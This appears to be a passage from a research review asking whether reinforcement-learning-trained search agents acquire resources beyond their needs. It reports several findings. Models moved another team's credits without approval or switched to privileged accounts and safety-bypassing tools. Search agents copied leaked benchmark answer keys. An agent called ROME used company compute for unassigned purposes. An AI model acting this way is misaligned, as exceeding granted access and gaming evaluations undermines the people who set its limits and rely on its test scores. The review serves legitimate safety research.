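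The most revealing result would be an agent that searched less but gathered more information in some other way that carried no penalty. The SAAS agents could not have shown this, because searching was their only way to gather information.

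## Tests for acquiring things other than search results

If an agent gathers things for their own sake, it should also take accounts, permissions, money, computing power or stored data that its task doesn't need. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on agents trained to search. The closest evidence comes from general-purpose models and from search agents that found the answers to test questions online.

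One reason may be that developers give search agents little to acquire besides search results. For instance, the Python tool that Nguyen and colleagues gave their Salesforce agents blocked file access and kept nothing from one run to the next, so an agent with a general urge to acquire things would have had almost no chance to show it. *MiroThinker* describes an agent that could also set up a Linux workspace, run commands and download files from the internet. Counting the files it downloaded but never opened would be an easy first test.

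### Written answers about instrumental goals

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained on human preferences. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, hacking and self-copying. The tested model describes what it would do, and a second model judges the answer. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in size, data and earlier training.

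Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by testing one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The model first imitated examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. These are some of the results:

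| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference pairs | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise in the share of instrumental answers, followed by a fall. Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 may be due to chance, since it is only six answers above where that stage started. The later fall is much clearer. In a larger version of the model, the share also fell, from 35.5% after imitation training to 22.4% at the end. Evidently, these models were not more likely to give instrumental answers after being rewarded for correct ones.

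The method has several weaknesses. Some scenarios invite the behavior they test for. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference and has to say how it would handle skeptics, including any steps that people might not notice. The two judge models agreed on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at step 200. The researchers cut off each response at 1,024 tokens. If the model learned to reason for longer, some later responses may have ended before they reached a plan, which would lower the rate.

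The result is only loosely relevant to search agents, because the training did not involve search and the model wrote plans rather than taking actions. The benchmark's questions are also about things that would help the model, whereas an acquisitive tendency would show most clearly in taking things that don't help.

### Taking money and accounts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models behave in seven office-style tasks in a simulated workspace. Each task has an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service will slow down unless the model deals with a budget shortfall. The model can cut the service's usage or request an extension, or it can take the shortcut of moving credits from another team without approval. Shortcuts in other tasks include running a job on a more privileged account and hiding notes for future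 sessions. A program then checks the state of the workspace, so the main count of shortcuts taken does not depend on a judge's reading of the text.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The researchers also varied the conditions, with 210 runs in each:

| Shortcut | Approved procedure | Runs with the shortcut |
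|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Works | 4 |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 |
| Allowed and useful | Works | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | Works | 1 |

The test in the last row seems to be the closest anyone has come to offering an agent something it is free to take and has no use for. The models almost always left it alone. When they took a shortcut, the reason was usually that the approved procedure had failed. In 83 cases confirmed from the logs, a model took a shortcut to complete the task, and in 74 of these it had tried the approved procedure first. When the budget procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

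This is fairly good evidence that these models take things because those things are useful. It is weaker evidence about the effect of search training, because Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did not compare any model before and after such training. Each task also had only one useless shortcut, so an agent had no chance to accumulate anything, and 210 runs are too few to rule out a rate of one or two percent.

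### Tools with more access than the task needs

An agent can also acquire too much access by choosing a more powerful tool than it needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios for *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, each with six simulated tools that can all do the job, three with narrow access and three with broad access. To answer a question about a calendar, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace, including email. They made narrow tools return temporary errors, such as lost connections, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

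Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Even the highest rate doesn't show that a model is attracted to power. An agent that chose at random would pick a broad tool first in half the scenarios. If every narrow tool it picked returned an error and it then chose at random again, it would have used a broad tool in 75% of scenarios by its second turn. The high rates therefore show that many models do little to avoid broad access, which is a security problem.

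Errors explain most of GPT-5.2's choices of a broad tool. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Models also favored tools that removed obstacles over tools with a wider reach. Qwen3-8B used a tool that bypassed safety checks in 87.1% of the scenarios that offered one, but a tool that affected more users or systems than necessary in only 37.4%. If it were selecting tools for maximum reach, it should have used the second kind often too.

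Labeling tools by privilege tests more directly whether agents want authority. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, told agents how much privilege each tool had. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, whereas irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce them. An agent that wanted authority could have used the labels to find the most powerful tool. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a more privileged tool until the agent had tried the standard ones.

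*FORTIS* (2026) attributes over-privileged tool choices to more ordinary causes. Models tended to choose tools that required fewer inputs. They also treated a request about several items as needing a tool that covers everything, when they could have used a narrow tool once for each item.

Yang and colleagues trained much of the behavior away using imitation followed by GRPO, with a reward that penalized choosing broad tools too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. As with a penalty on searches, the drop doesn't explain why the model made those choices. They also tested models that another method had trained to refuse harmful requests. One chose broad tools slightly less often than before (62.5%, down from 68.8%), but the other chose them more often (60.7%, up from 50.4%). Restraint in one area may not carry over to another, so an agent that has learned to search less will not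 necessarily take less of anything else.

### Agents that find the answer key

Search agents have acquired the answers to benchmarks that test them, which their developers did not intend. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity. On about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark with its answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. One agent calculated its own answer, saw that the dataset gave a different one, and used the dataset's. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions in three benchmarks fell by about 15%.

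During training, an agent can get reward by finding a page that contains the answer and copying it, because an outcome reward gives the same score to a copied answer as to one the agent worked out. Such a page is the most useful one the agent can find. After finding it, an agent that searches in order to answer correctly would have little reason to keep searching, whereas an agent that hoards information would still have a reason to continue.

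Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied what agents do after they find leaked answers. They mainly tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, which had been trained to search with reinforcement learning, on six sets of medical questions. On one set, MedMCQA, the agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The share of its provisional answers that were correct rose from 19% on the turn when it found the leak to 79% on the next turn. On another set, MedQA, the share rose from 8% to 90%. In one example in the paper, the agent abandons its line of reasoning and goes straight to the answer.

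The agent did not always stop as soon as it found a leaked answer. On MedMCQA, it retrieved leaked answers on 769 turns across about 507 questions, or 1.5 times for each of those questions. Some of the repeats may have been sensible, because websites often list the answer options in a different order and the agent sometimes needed another turn or two to match them up. It averaged 16 turns per question on this set, so there is little sign that it collected copies of the answer key.

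An agent can also find an answer key without looking for one, because a search engine is likely to return a page that contains the exact wording of a question. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It hardly needed these pages, since it answered 97% correctly without web access and 99% with it.

Developers respond by blocking sites. The MiroMind team, for example, blocked its agent's tools from accessing Hugging Face. But blocking one site is not enough. When Han and colleagues also limited the agents to pages older than the benchmark, accuracy fell on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that newer pages on other sites were helping too.

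Anthropic corrected its published scores after finding similar cases on BrowseComp. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detection program flagged 11 unintended solutions by the model's multi-agent version. Anthropic updated its blocklist and ran those problems again, and the agents still solved 8 of them, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic flagged another 11, and the agents solved 5 of them on the second attempt. In 13 of these 22 cases, the agents could reach the answer without the leak.

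If answer keys were available during training, they would probably lower the number of searches. A rollout that finds a key early is short and correct, so GRPO would reinforce it.

### Computing power used for unassigned purposes

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes something much closer to an acquisitive tendency. It says that during reinforcement learning, an agent called ROME used the company's computing power for purposes that were neither requested nor needed for its tasks.

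Unlike many extra searches, this use of computing power did not help ROME with its task. It also left less computing power for training.

The team matched the incidents to particular rollouts and saw them in several runs, so the evidence doesn't rest on a single log. But the report gives no rate and no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning. The team calls the incidents "instrumental side effects" of such training, though it is unclear what goal they served if the task didn't need them. If the reward had been reinforcing this behavior, we would expect it to become more frequent during training, but the team found no clear pattern over time. The model may have picked up the behavior from text it read or rollouts it imitated. ROME also trained mainly on software tasks and could run code far more freely than most search agents, so although the case shows that a trained agent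 can take resources it wasn't given, it doesn't show that learning to search leads to this.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would compare the same model before and after search training, and offer it things that are available but useless. Researchers could start from a small open model and teach it the format of every tool in the experiment. Otherwise, an agent might take more things after training only because it had become better at writing tool calls. They would then train four versions:

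- One learns to search with a plain outcome reward.
- One gets the same reward plus a bonus for each tool call.
- One gets the plain reward, but with a loss that favors long rollouts.
- One learns mathematics with an outcome reward and never searches.

Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, perhaps five, for a total of twenty. That is realistic for a small model, since Jayadas and colleagues completed nine runs.

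In the tests, the agents would answer questions using a search tool and a few other tools that let them open an account, reserve computing time, claim credits, request access to a folder or save files. The instructions would say that all of this is free and allowed. Whatever an agent takes should carry over to the next question, so that it can accumulate. The items would be useless for the question in most tests but helpful in some, a contrast that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also built into their tasks. An agent that ignores even the helpful items may not have understood the offer.

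The items an agent can acquire in these tests should look as little like search results as possible. DeepDiver's heavier searching carried over to long-form writing, so a habit of searching can spread to new tasks. An agent with that habit might well open a folder of documents, but the habit would be a weaker explanation for reserving computing time.

Half of the questions should be ones the starting model reliably answers from memory. The researchers would test every agent with free searches, then tell it that each search now lowers its score, and finally train it further with a real penalty and test it again. The other items would stay free throughout. The results would bear on the five explanations for growth in searching as follows:

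| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Agents stop searching on easy questions once they hear of the penalty, and take no more unneeded items than the starting model | Searching fits the task |
| Heavy searching appears only in runs with the bonus | Searching earns a bonus |
| Heavy searching appears only in runs with the loss that favors long rollouts | Artefact of the loss |
| Agents keep searching on easy questions when the penalty exceeds any possible benefit, but leave the unneeded items | Habit that outlasts its use |
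| Agents take more unneeded items than the starting model, and go on taking them after the penalty has cut their searches | General acquisitive tendency |

The explanations don't exclude each other, so one experiment could produce more than one of these results. If the version trained on mathematics also took more unneeded items, the cause would be reinforcement learning in general rather than training on search.

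Such a test needs many rollouts because the behavior is rare. In *Instrumental Choices*, models took the useless shortcut about once in 210 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in 200 to one in 50, researchers would need roughly 860 rollouts before training and 860 after. The agents might also suspect they are being tested and behave differently. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

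A rougher version of the test would need no training. Researchers could offer the same useless items to Tongyi DeepResearch and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model it was built from, because both are open. A difference could come from any stage of Tongyi's training, including the rollouts it imitated, but if Tongyi took no more than the original model, that would count against a strong tendency to acquire things.
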